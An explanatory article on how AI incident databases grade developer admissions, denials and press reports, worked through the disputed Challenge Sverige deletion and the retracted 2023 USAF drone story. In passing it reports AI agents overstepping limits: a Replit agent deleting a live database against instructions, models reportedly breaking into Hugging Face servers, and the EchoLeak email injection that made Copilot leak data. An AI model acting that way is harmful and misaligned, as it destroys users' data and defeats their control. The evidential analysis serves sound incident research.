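# Confirmed and alleged AI incidents: how to weigh developer disclosures, preprints and third-party reports

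## What an AI incident record is and what it claims

An AI incident is a specific event in which an artificial intelligence system played a meaningful part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Examples include a self-driving car striking a pedestrian and a lawyer filing a brief that cites court decisions a chatbot made up. Since 2018 several organisations have built public databases of such events, modelled partly on aviation's records of accidents and computer security's records of software flaws. Product managers and researchers use them to learn which failures have already happened.

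The people who keep these databases rarely witness or investigate an event themselves, and work instead from published company statements, news stories, court filings, research papers and social media posts. Some of those accounts come from people who examined the logs or suffered the loss, and others from people who only read about it. An incident counts as confirmed when a party in a position to know has established it through an admission, an official finding or evidence that others can check. It is alleged when a source has only asserted it. This distinction can be hard to apply because one record usually contains several claims, and the evidence may be strong for one and very weak for another.

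### Incidents, hazards, reports and records

Much of the vocabulary comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors issued the second version of their rules on 1 October 2026. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The definition includes "alleged" because AIID collects public allegations without ruling on whether each is true. An entry means that somebody made a specific claim in public and an editor judged it to be within scope.

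A report is a source document about an event, such as an article, a court filing or a company's postmortem. A record is the database's short account of the event, usually about 500 characters, which an editor writes from one or more reports. The AI Incident Database (AIID) calls the record an "incident ID". A later lawsuit or regulator's notice about the same event becomes another report in the existing record. On AIID's *ai agent systems* page, for instance, one record contains 12 reports about OpenAI models that reportedly broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Sean McGregor wrote in AIID's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), that this design preserves several viewpoints, since people often disagree about what a fair description of an incident is. But the number of reports is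 a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because a dozen articles may all rest on one press release.

Editors use a but-for test to decide whether an AI system is implicated. They ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. If it would have, they exclude the event from the database. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposed employees' data through ordinary faulty access controls, which is excluded because no AI component caused the leak. The system need not be the only cause or even the main one, and it need not have malfunctioned. A fraudster's use of a cloned voice to trick a victim passes the test, even though the cloning tool worked as he intended.

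A case counts as near harm if the system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system stopped it. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is built in. The rule is sensible, but it makes classification depend on who or what intervened, and outsiders may have only the operator's account of that.

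A hazard is a danger or weakness that has not yet led to a specific harmful event. AIID calls it an "issue", a category that McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* after a backlog of submissions that described risks but no event. One was an article on how slight changes to a street sign could fool an image classifier, a weakness nobody had yet exploited. "Hazard" is the term used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) expected it to become the standard word and planned for AIID to adopt it, but the 2026 guide still uses "issue". The OECD also defines "incident" more narrowly than AIID, as an event with actual harm, so the robot that the worker switched off is an incident for AIID but at most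 a hazard for the OECD.

### Who keeps the records

The Responsible AI Collaborative manages the AI Incident Database (AIID), which McGregor launched and still directs. Anyone may submit a report, and human editors decide how to handle it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in AIID and 5,866 submissions in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, who mostly send in what they happen to read. Most submissions are news articles, and the rest include academic papers, legal filings and social media posts.

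The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which relies far more on software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and another model writes the title, summary and severity rating from three of the articles. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the news. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. The incident count is about six times AIID's, but part of the gap is duplication, because AIM attaches articles to an event for only four days and a later story can enter as a new event.

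Charlie Pownall founded a third database, AIAAIC, in 2019, according to beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as an open resource, independent of government and industry, that began as a private project on reputational risk. Like AIID, it takes public submissions, which its editors review, and draws mainly on news and trade media, as Richards, Benn and Zilka note in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024. AIAAIC counts an event as an incident only if it is sudden, "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, according to the definition quoted in *A Closer Look at the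 Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025).

The newest of the four is the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), which covers AI agents, meaning systems that act through other software or in the physical world with authority someone has delegated to them. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, researchers' write-ups, court and regulatory records, the press and older incident databases. They found 602 candidates and kept 487 records after merging duplicates. Each record must have at least one source the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation from it; the team excluded 52 leads without such support. The registry's website belongs to Enkrypt AI, while the paper lists its authors under the software company Anaconda. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest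 that bears on what they collected and how they labelled it.

Enkrypt AI calls its Agent Incident Registry (AIR) a "verified registry" on its website, but Kumar and colleagues write in *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) that a quotation establishes that a source made a claim and does not validate every detail of it. Verifying an incident in this sense means checking its citation. Appearing in several databases also adds little to an event's credibility, because AIR searches the other databases for leads, and AIID and AIM probably draw on many of the same newspapers.

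### Five claims in one report

An incident report typically makes five separate claims: that the event happened, that an AI system was involved, that the system caused the event, that it acted without instruction, and that harm followed. In an invented example, a newspaper reports that a hotel's AI booking agent "went rogue" overnight and cancelled forty reservations, leaving guests without rooms.

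The forty reservations may have vanished because a clerk deleted them by mistake, with no AI involved. Or the agent may have been sending confirmation emails from the booking system that night while an old rule in the payment software cancelled every booking with an expired card. In that case the AI was involved but did not cause the loss, which would have happened without it. The agent may instead have cancelled the bookings because the night manager typed "clear all unpaid bookings", in which case the AI caused the event on instruction. Or the agent may have acted unprompted, but the hotel restored the bookings from a backup before any guest noticed, and no harm followed.

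Harm can be real even when the claims about the AI are false. If a hotel clerk deleted the bookings and the software was blamed, the guests would still have no rooms. Photographs of them waiting in the lobby would be strong evidence of harm, but they wouldn't show whether the software caused it. In real incidents, it is easy to mistake evidence of harm for evidence about the AI, because the damage is often the part that outsiders can see.

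AIID's test for including an event covers four of the five claims. Editors ask whether there was a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, and harm or credible near harm. They also ask whether the evidence is adequate. They do not ask whether the system acted without instruction, because deliberate misuse also qualifies, so a sound AIID record can leave open whether an agent "went rogue".

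AIR uses several fields to code how an incident came about. One gives the causal role: the agent acted, a person acted on its output, someone attacked the AI, or a tester merely elicited a response from it. Another records how independently the system acted, and a third records whether an adversary triggered the event. Kumar and colleagues still marked 113 of their 487 records as debatable on causal role. Part of the difficulty is limited access to evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public data leave out information such as an agent's browser history and its chain of thought (the running text in which a model works through a task). Showing that an agent acted without instruction also requires seeing its instructions, which usually only the user and the developer have.

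### Realized harm and demonstrated capability

The fifth claim, harm, requires distinguishing realized harm, which happened to a real party, from a demonstrated capability, which appeared only in a test or proof of concept. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two events from the summer of 2025. In July, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. In June, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send private data to an outsider without the user clicking on the email. AIR lists this attack, known as EchoLeak, as demonstrated because nobody had documented harm to a customer, even though the product was in commercial use and the paper on the attack has "real-world" in its title.

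AIR classes an incident as realized if a real party suffered the consequence. This can include research demonstrations. One from 2026 qualified because its code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. AIID would file most proofs of concept as issues, whereas AIR gives them numbered records alongside the real losses, and well under half of AIR's records involve realized harm. Incident counts from the two databases are therefore not comparable.

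The label "demonstrated" does not imply doubt, because a laboratory attack that others can repeat may have far better evidence than a real loss supported only by one customer's account.

### Primary and secondary sources

A primary source is a document by someone with direct knowledge of the fact in question. A secondary source relays what others said. Few people have direct knowledge of all five claims, so the same document can be a primary source for one claim and a secondary source for another.

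In the hotel case, the manager's written account is a primary source for the event and the harm, because she saw the empty booking screen and paid for rooms elsewhere. If she adds that the AI did it, but knows this only because the software company told her by phone, her account is a secondary source for the AI's role. The company's log of the agent's commands is a primary source for what the agent did and what instructions it received. The log doesn't show how many guests slept in the lobby, and any figure for that in the company's press release is secondary. The newspaper story is secondary except for anything the reporter saw in person.

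The Hugging Face record also involves two companies, neither of whose statements is a primary source for the whole incident. Hugging Face could know that somebody had entered its servers and what they touched there, while OpenAI could know what its models had done and under which instructions. The database record is a secondary source for everything about the event, even when each attached report is primary, because an editor (or, in AIM, a language model) has condensed it from other people's words.

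### Uncertainty in AIID's own records

Paeth and colleagues looked for gaps in this information in practice. They reviewed AIID's more than 750 incidents, and two classification schemes that analysts had applied to some of them, for cases that were hard to handle under the editing rules. Four of the five researchers are or were connected with AIID or the organisation behind it, so they know the material closely. Their review is qualitative and identifies kinds of gap, but it doesn't count how many records have each one.

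They distinguish facts that are unavailable to an editor from facts that nobody can now recover. A model's configuration may be unavailable because the company has not published it. But the company's logs may also have recorded too little or been destroyed, and then even a law that forces disclosure would not recover the missing facts.

Even complete records may not show whether a system caused a harm. Saying that it did means that the harm would not have happened without it, and Paeth and colleagues note that such counterfactual questions may be impossible to answer. AIID's but-for test involves the same question, which explains why Atherton and McGregor ask only what would "probably" have happened.

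The extent of harm is often unclear too. Editors may not know how many people a system reached or harmed, and some harms are spread so thinly that no single victim can be identified. One AIID record concerns YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more election-fraud content to the users most sceptical of the result, but it is unclear whether this harmed any one viewer. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal certainly harmed individuals. Authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Even in that case, Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when the algorithm entered the process or when the damage ended.

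Severity is hardest to judge for harms that leave no injury or financial loss to measure. Analysts using a harm classification from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had difficulty telling whether an intangible harm had definitely occurred or only could have. Better definitions reduced disagreement between analysts but did not eliminate it.

The second scheme, which classifies the technical causes of failures, already offered one remedy. It marks each finding as "known" or "potential" and keeps the passage the finding is based on, so later editors can revise the label. At the time of the review, it covered 188 incidents, roughly a quarter of the database. AIID's basic editing method had no equivalent, and the main sign of doubt in most records was a word such as "reportedly" or "allegedly" in the title.

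## What "confirmed" and "alleged" mean

A reader who sees "reportedly" in a record's title knows that something in the record is unproven, but can't tell whether the doubt is about the event, the AI's part in it or the harm. A more informative record would give each of the five component claims its own status, which in most cases would be confirmed, alleged, disputed or refuted.

### The four statuses

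A confirmed claim rests on an admission, an official finding or evidence that others can check. Official findings come from bodies such as courts, regulators and accident investigators, which can usually demand documents and testimony. A company's inquiry into itself or a supplier is not an official finding, but the company can publish the logs it found so that others can check them.

A claim is alleged when its only support is a source's assertion. It becomes disputed when another source denies it and neither side has published evidence that settles the question. It is refuted when an admission, an official finding or checkable evidence shows it is false. Even a firm denial from a company does not refute a claim on its own.

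"Confirmed" and "alleged" describe the kind of evidence behind a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. An allegation may well be true, especially if it comes from a careful engineer who watched the event. A company may also confirm a claim and later discover that it misread its own logs.

In the invented hotel example from the previous section, each claim has its own status. The manager has receipts for the rooms she paid for elsewhere, so the event and the harm are confirmed. The agent's role is alleged, because she knows of it only from a phone call. If the software company then denies it, the agent's role is disputed. If the company publishes a log that shows a clerk deleting the bookings by hand, the agent's role is refuted, but forty guests have still lost their rooms. A single label for the whole incident would then be misleading, because "confirmed" would suggest that the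 AI did it and "refuted" would suggest that nothing happened.

The claims that an AI system caused an event and that it acted without instruction both depend on the claim that it was involved. Evidence that refutes involvement therefore refutes all three, and proof that the system acted without instruction also proves that it was involved.

Five statuses per incident may be too many for editors who handle thousands of submissions and for readers who want a single answer. A database with room for only one label should use the status of the claim that the AI caused the event, because an event is an AI incident only if that claim is true. The loss of the hotel bookings would then be labelled "disputed", even with forty receipts on file.

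### Recording allegations without ruling on them

AIID's editors do not assign a status because the database's governing principle, according to Atherton and McGregor, is to record allegations without ruling on them. Editors word the title to show how well supported a claim is, and the guide sets out which wording suits which evidence.

| What the sources show | How editors word the title |
|---|---|
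| An allegation or a pending lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly", "purportedly" or "was alleged to have" |
| A company or institution admits the event but no wider wrongdoing | State the admitted event directly, and keep cautious wording for contested causes or harm |
| A court or regulator formally finds a violation | State the finding directly, and name the body where useful |
| A settlement without an admission | Continue to describe the wrongdoing as alleged |
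| A dispute over whether material is authentic or AI-generated | Attribute the judgement, as in "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated" |

The rule on admissions already treats claims separately, since it lets an editor state the event as fact and keep "allegedly" for the cause. Under the rule on settlements, a payment isn't proof of guilt. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so a lawsuit can run for years and end with the central claim still uncertain. Editors drop the qualifier when the evidence is strong. For example, the guide's model title about the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell states that its emergency motion in a bankruptcy case "Contained AI-Generated Legal Errors".

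Editors may also use a record's notes field to explain that the AI's involvement is disputed, though the guide says to write such notes sparingly. According to the guide, "implicated" does not mean that the developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect.

This policy makes sense because AIID's editors have no power to demand server logs, so a ruling on who deleted what would often be a guess. Waiting for a court to decide would keep an event out of the database for years, and some events never reach a court. An early record also lets editors add evidence as it emerges. At least one source must still support the essential event, and the editor must be able to describe the remaining uncertainty without speculating.

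The drawback is that "allegedly" covers a very wide range of evidence, from an anonymous tip to a lawsuit with forty pages of exhibits. Counting records also hides the distinction, because an alleged incident adds one to the total just as an admitted one does. AIID's standard fields list an "alleged developer", an "alleged deployer" and "alleged" harmed parties in every record, even when the developer has admitted everything, so the word in those fields gives no information about the evidence. Finally, the guide recommends titles that will not need replacing after each new development. That is practical for a large archive, but a denial published a week later may never change the title.

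### Grading the evidence

The alternative is to assign each record a level of confidence. AIR, the registry of incidents involving AI agents, uses two levels, high and medium. Kumar and colleagues preferred a source close to the event, such as the vendor, the researcher who found a flaw, a security advisory, a court or a regulator. When they could not obtain the originating source, they could use a secondary report instead, and they marked the record as medium-confidence. Of their 487 records, 457 are high-confidence and 30 are medium-confidence. They keep the 52 leads they excluded in a separate quarantine and do not count them in the registry's statistics.

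Unlike the adverbs in AIID's titles, grades let a reader test whether doubtful records change a result. Of the 336 AIR records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involve realized harm. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the high-confidence records, the figure was 70 of 314 (22%), so their result hardly depends on the weaker evidence. They also tested the effect of doubtful labels. Among all 380 records in which an agent acted, including robots and vehicles, 33% involve realized harm. Depending on how the records with a debatable causal role are labeled, that share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%.

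The same figures also suggest that keeping only the best-supported records could leave out a disproportionate share of realized harm. Subtracting one set from the other leaves 22 medium-confidence records, of which 11 (50%) involve realized harm, compared with 22% of the high-confidence ones. The numbers are small, but the difference is plausible because researchers who demonstrate an attack publish their own paper, while a firm that loses its data may say nothing and leave the story to a reporter.

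AIR's grades distinguish very few records, because about 94% share the top grade. The grade reflects the source of the supporting quotation, so a vendor's statement can rank high even if its account of the cause is self-serving. Each record gets a single grade, even when the loss is well documented and the cause is not. A second reviewer checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so Kumar and colleagues give no figure for how often two people would agree independently.

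Intelligence services have long used the Admiralty code, which NATO adopted, to rate a source separately from its information. The source gets a letter, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, or F if nobody can judge its reliability. The information gets a number, from 1 if other independent sources confirm it to 5 if it is improbable, or 6 if nobody can judge its truth. A doubtful rumour from a trusted source might be rated B4, and a stranger's story that several independent witnesses confirm might be rated F1.

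The separation is useful for AI incidents because respected newspapers often relay claims they cannot check. But the letter rates a source's general reliability, and the same source may know a lot about one claim and nothing about another. A broadcaster, for example, knows its own schedule far better than it knows what happened on a contractor's server. The numbers also depend on analysts noticing when two apparently independent sources share an origin. The code would suit incident records well if it were applied to each claim separately, but an editor would then have to make ten judgements about every event.

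A database could use both policies. Its titles could follow AIID's wording, so that ordinary readers see the doubt, and its data could include a grade for each claim, so that researchers can filter by grade.

### The Challenge Sverige

A Swedish case in October 2026 produced nearly every kind of statement that these policies have to handle. The second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition made by the production company Mastiff for the broadcaster TV4, was due to start on 22 November. On 14 October the newspaper Aftonbladet reported, from unnamed sources, that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server that held the edited material, and that the agent had permanently deleted the whole finished season, along with many hundreds of days' work. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised the story that morning for the news service Omni. TV4 confirmed a "technical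 breakdown" and said that it did not know of the AI claim.

TV4's account developed over the day, and the fullest chronology is in The Insider's Russian-language report, *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The show's press officer, Ludvig Ternstedt, said the production team had told TV4 that a technical fault had made the edited material disappear. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment and referred questions to TV4. Mia Lindqvist, TV4's programme director, then said that this was not a case of an "independently acting AI agent". She added that most production companies now use AI, and that the main problem was the failure of Mastiff's backup. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that an investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI".

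TV4's own newsroom repeated the AI claim before adding Lindqvist's denial, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, which relays a Euronews article. That suggests confusion inside the company, though a newsroom often has no better access to management than its competitors.

The order of the statements affects how much weight they deserve. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* points out that Lindqvist ruled out an independent agent before the investigation, while also saying it was unclear what had happened. She may have been repeating an assurance from Mastiff, but she had not yet seen any results. The investigation is hard to assess. Omni's summary appeared at 11.11, and TV4 announced its finding about four hours later. The investigation may have started before the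 story circulated, since Mastiff had already told TV4 about the loss.

TV4 did not publish the evidence behind its finding, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company kept the details private. Five days after the first story, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported the same conclusion and quoted Lindqvist as saying the raw material survived. The article, written for the trade publication TVBEurope, contains no log, timeline, account of who deleted what, or statement from Mastiff.

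Other writers went well beyond this evidence, in both directions. Priestley's headline presents TV4's denial as a fact. On 16 October, *Az AI gondolt egyet, és törölt egy még be nem mutatott sorozatot* (2026), from the Hungarian site Infostart, had opened by saying that the AI decided to delete the season, and it mentioned TV4's denial only near the end. It also describes the unnamed sources as Mastiff employees, a detail missing from Örn's summary. If this is right, the sources may have been close enough to know what happened. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) was more careful, and on the first afternoon described the AI claims as disputed.

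### What "human factor" rules out

"The human factor" could describe at least three events at Mastiff. In the simplest, an employee deleted the project by hand and no AI was involved. In another, an employee gave an AI agent access to the server with permission to delete files, and the agent deleted the season while doing another job. A manager could fairly call that human error, because somebody chose to grant the access. In a third, an employee told the agent to clear old files but named the wrong folder, and the agent cleared that folder.

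AIID would probably count both cases with an agent as AI incidents. Its but-for test covers authority delegated to a system, so the AI remains part of the chain of events even if someone granted it access carelessly. Lindqvist's first denial leaves both cases partly open. An agent that followed a mistaken instruction was not acting independently, and a manager might say the same of an agent that misused access an employee had given it.

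TV4's later wording, "not AI", goes further. The natural reading is that no AI deleted the files, and Priestley takes it that way, writing that the investigation found "no AI involved". But TV4 was explaining an embarrassing delay, so it may have been assigning blame and have meant only that a person was responsible. TV4 could have ended the doubt by saying whether Mastiff had an agent on its server, but it did not do so in the coverage up to 19 October. Lindqvist's remark that most production companies use AI leaves open the possibility that Mastiff had one.

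The status of each claim on that evidence is as follows.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished edit was lost | TV4 confirmed it, on information from Mastiff | None | Confirmed |
| An AI system was involved | Aftonbladet's unnamed sources | TV4's finding, without published evidence | Disputed |
| The AI caused the loss | The same unnamed sources | The same finding | Disputed |
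| The AI acted without instruction | Implied in many retellings | Lindqvist's denial | Disputed |
| Harm followed | TV4 moved the premiere to 2027 and must have the season edited again | None | Confirmed |

The claim that the AI acted without instruction has the weakest support. Örn wrote in a summary that Mastiff let the agent in and the agent deleted the project, but did not mention what anyone had asked it to do. Tom's Hardware likewise found no report of the agent's role on the server. Phrases such as "rogue agent" may therefore come from the writers who retold the story rather than from Aftonbladet's sources.

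The harm is confirmed, but its size is partly alleged. TV4 is an authority on its own schedule, but the figure of several hundred days' work comes from the unnamed sources. "Erased beyond recovery" also needs qualifying, because the editing was lost but the original footage survived.

TV4's investigation does not refute the AI claim, because TV4 is not a court or a regulator, the server belonged to another company, and no outsider can check the finding. The finding still deserves some weight, because TV4 commissioned the programme and could press Mastiff for answers, and it blamed human error at Mastiff rather than clearing its own supplier. A published record of the deletion command would settle much of the question if it showed whether a person or a program issued the command. A username might not be enough, because agents often work through an employee's account.

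Under AIID's wording table, an editor could write "TV4 Lost Edited Season of The Challenge Sverige, Reportedly After AI Agent Deleted It". This invented title applies "reportedly" only to the disputed cause, whereas "AI Agent Reportedly Deleted Edited Season" would cast equal doubt on the confirmed loss. AIR's data stop on 5 September 2026, before the event, but the case would probably be medium-confidence there if it qualified at all, since only a newspaper's unnamed sources support an agent's role. In the Admiralty code, the AI claim might be F3, meaning that the source's reliability cannot be judged and the information is possibly true.

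### How much a report or a denial should change one's mind

An AI claim described as "disputed" may be likely or unlikely. To judge which, it helps to compare how probable each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally probable either way and should not change anyone's view of the claim. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the evidence counts.

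The calculation uses odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Odds of 1:4 mean one chance in five, or 20%. To take account of new evidence, one multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

*new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)*

The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often broadcasters deny such stories or how often newspapers get them right. Assuming the season was deleted, the claim is that an AI agent did it.

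Suppose that, before reading anything about the cause, a reader puts the odds that the claim is true at 1:4, because people delete files by mistake, disks fail, and AI agents with access to editing servers are fairly new. Then Aftonbladet publishes its story. Suppose a newspaper would print such a story in 40% of cases where the claim is true and, because sources sometimes repeat office rumours, in 10% of cases where it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds rise to 1:1, a probability of 50%.

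Next, TV4 denies the claim. Suppose a company in this position would issue a denial 70% of the time if the claim were true and 95% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74, so the odds fall from 1:1 to 0.74:1, a probability of about 42%. The denial changes the claim's status from alleged to disputed but lowers its probability by only eight percentage points.

An admission would have changed the odds far more. Suppose a company would admit such a mistake 30% of the time if it had happened and only 1% of the time if it hadn't, since people rarely admit to mistakes they didn't make. If TV4 had responded to Aftonbladet's story with an admission, the odds would have risen by a factor of 30, from 1:1 to 30:1, which is a probability of about 97%.

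| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report of the cause | – | 1:4 | 20% |
| Aftonbladet's story | 4 | 1:1 | 50% |
| Then a denial | 0.74 | 0.74:1 | 42% |
| Or, in place of the denial, an admission | 30 | 30:1 | 97% |

The difference arises because companies usually deny claims whether or not they are true, so a denial gives little information. A denial would be much stronger evidence from a company with a record of admitting to true claims. If TV4 would deny a true story only 5% of the time and a false one 95% of the time, its denial would have a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.95 and would cut the probability that the story is true from 50% to 5%. Anyone who thinks TV4's statement settles the matter is in effect assuming that TV4 would deny a true story about that rarely.

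Checkable evidence can count as strongly against a claim as an admission counts for it. For example, Mastiff might publish a full log in which an employee deletes the project by hand. If such a log would appear 30% of the time when the AI claim is false and 1% of the time when it is true, the ratio is 1/30, and the claim's probability would drop from 42% to about 2%. It would then be fair to call the claim "refuted". The value of TV4's investigation depends on how much evidence of this kind it contained, which outsiders cannot see.

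The starting odds also matter a great deal. Someone who thinks agents already cause half of all such losses would start at 1:1 and, after the same story and the same denial, end at about 75%. Someone who thinks agents cause one in twenty would end at about 13%. These two people can give the story and the denial the same weight and still disagree about the case. The method shows that their disagreement is about the starting odds, but it can't resolve it without better data on how edits are usually lost.

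Each component claim needs its own probability. If the chance that an agent deleted the season is 42%, the chance that it did so without instruction must be lower. If half of all deletions by agents happen without instruction, the "rogue agent" version that made the story popular has a probability of only 21%.

### Counting the same report twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds information the others lack. News coverage rarely meets this condition. More than ten outlets in nine languages reported the claim about *The Challenge Sverige*, but their accounts appear to trace back to Aftonbladet's unnamed sources.

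Many of them did so through intermediaries. Infostart credits another Hungarian site, hvg.hu, which had followed an article by CyberNews. In *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI*, Riley Utley of CinemaBlend notes that she took the story from Aftonbladet by way of Futurism. In Vietnam, Kiến Thức's *AI bị nghi xóa sạch bản dựng chương trình truyền hình* relies on Tom's Hardware. In Denmark, B.T. published its version within about two hours of Omni's. The headline of Elmelund (2026), in *Medie*, credits the claim to someone else by beginning with the Danish word for "media outlet".

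Suppose Aftonbladet's story has already appeared. An editor in Budapest or Hanoi who is considering a rewrite has no access to Mastiff's server and will decide on other grounds, such as whether readers will enjoy the story. The rewrite is therefore about equally likely to appear whether the AI claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio, given the original, is 1. After ten rewrites, the odds are still 1:1 × 1¹⁰, or 1:1.

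A reader who took all eleven articles for independent reports, each with a ratio of 4, would multiply the odds by 4¹¹, or 4,194,304. The starting odds of 1:4 would become more than a million to one in favour. The reader would then be almost certain that an AI agent had erased the season, based only on one newspaper's unnamed sources. Hardly anyone does this calculation explicitly, but the feeling that "everyone is reporting it" leads to the same mistake.

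Denials can mislead in the same way. TV4 made several statements on 14 October, and trade publications repeated them, as C21Media did in *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay*. These statements all came from the same company, and a company that has issued one denial is very likely to stand by it. Counting three denials separately at 0.74 each would wrongly lower the probability from 50% to about 29%. Only the statement after the investigation might deserve extra weight, because TV4 may have learned more from Mastiff by then.

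A rewrite can still be useful to a reader who has not seen the original, especially if it separates confirmed claims from alleged ones. 24 Канал's *Через імовірну помилку ШІ втратили сотні днів роботи над телешоу*, a Ukrainian account based on TechRadar, reports that TV4 had confirmed the loss of the files but not the AI's role. VICE's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* states in its opening paragraph that an AI agent deleted the season, although its headline presents this as a question. Both articles rely on Aftonbladet for the cause, so neither adds evidence for or against the AI's role.

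New reporting can add evidence, unlike more articles that repeat the same account. According to 24 Канал, TechRadar asked TV4 and Mastiff for comment, and a detailed answer from either could have been new evidence. So could an account from a second employee who saw the deletion firsthand. If that account also had a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability would rise from 42% to about 75%.

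## Why primary sources are preferred to press coverage

Ten articles that copy one account are no better as evidence than the account itself, so an editor who wants to know what happened should find that account and read it. AIID and AIR both follow some version of this rule. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Retelling loses qualifications, such as "in a test" or "according to one employee".
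2. Most coverage of an incident derives from one origin.
3. Only the origin shows how anyone knows the fact.
4. A record should therefore rest on the origin, wherever an editor can open it.

All three premises are roughly right but have exceptions. A 2023 story about a US Air Force drone is a good test because it went from a conference to worldwide headlines to a correction in about ten days.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

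On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference on air and space combat at its London headquarters, with just under 70 speakers in two parallel tracks. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) summarised it for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* and warned readers that the article was only a "snapshot".

One of the speakers was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Willison (2023) quoted part of the passage about his talk in a blog post on 1 June, which preserves the early wording. According to that passage, Hamilton described "one simulated test" in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, while a human gave the final go or no-go. In this account, training had reinforced destroying the missiles as the preferred option, so the system treated the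 human's refusals as interference with its mission and attacked the operator in the simulation.

The story spread quickly. PC Gamer's *A US Air Force AI drone simulation* reported in its headline that the drone had gone rogue and killed its simulated operator. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* was named after the computer network that kills people in the *Terminator* films. Hundreds of people shared a Twitter post, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), that retold the story and added that the Air Force then trained the drone to spare humans and it attacked communication towers instead.

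Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* reports that the society, asked for comment by the news site Motherboard, replied by email that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. On 2 June the society put a notice on its website. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible. Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek, who said, also on 2 June, that the service had conducted no such simulation.

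The claim that the test took place counts as refuted because the only person known to have made it retracted it. A little doubt remains, since Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run. AIID would normally exclude the story anyway. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to presume that thought experiments and errors confined to testing are out of scope, so even a real simulation would probably not have qualified.

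### What retelling loses

The Twitter post left out the most important qualification. None of its five sentences mentions a simulation, and the word appears only in an attached screenshot. Someone who read only the text would have concluded that a drone had attacked real people.

Defence Connect changed the explanation for the drone's behaviour. It wrote that the drone had decided it would be "more efficient" to remove its operator than to wait for approval. In the passage that Willison copied, the cause was the operator's refusals, and waiting played no part. An engineer who believed Defence Connect's version might try to speed up approvals, when the problem as first described was what the training rewarded.

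Qualifications can be lost each time a report is retold, and the losses accumulate. If each writer works only from the previous version and keeps a given qualification 90% of the time, the chance that it survives five retellings is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The 90% is illustrative, and real writers sometimes go back to an earlier version and restore a dropped qualification.

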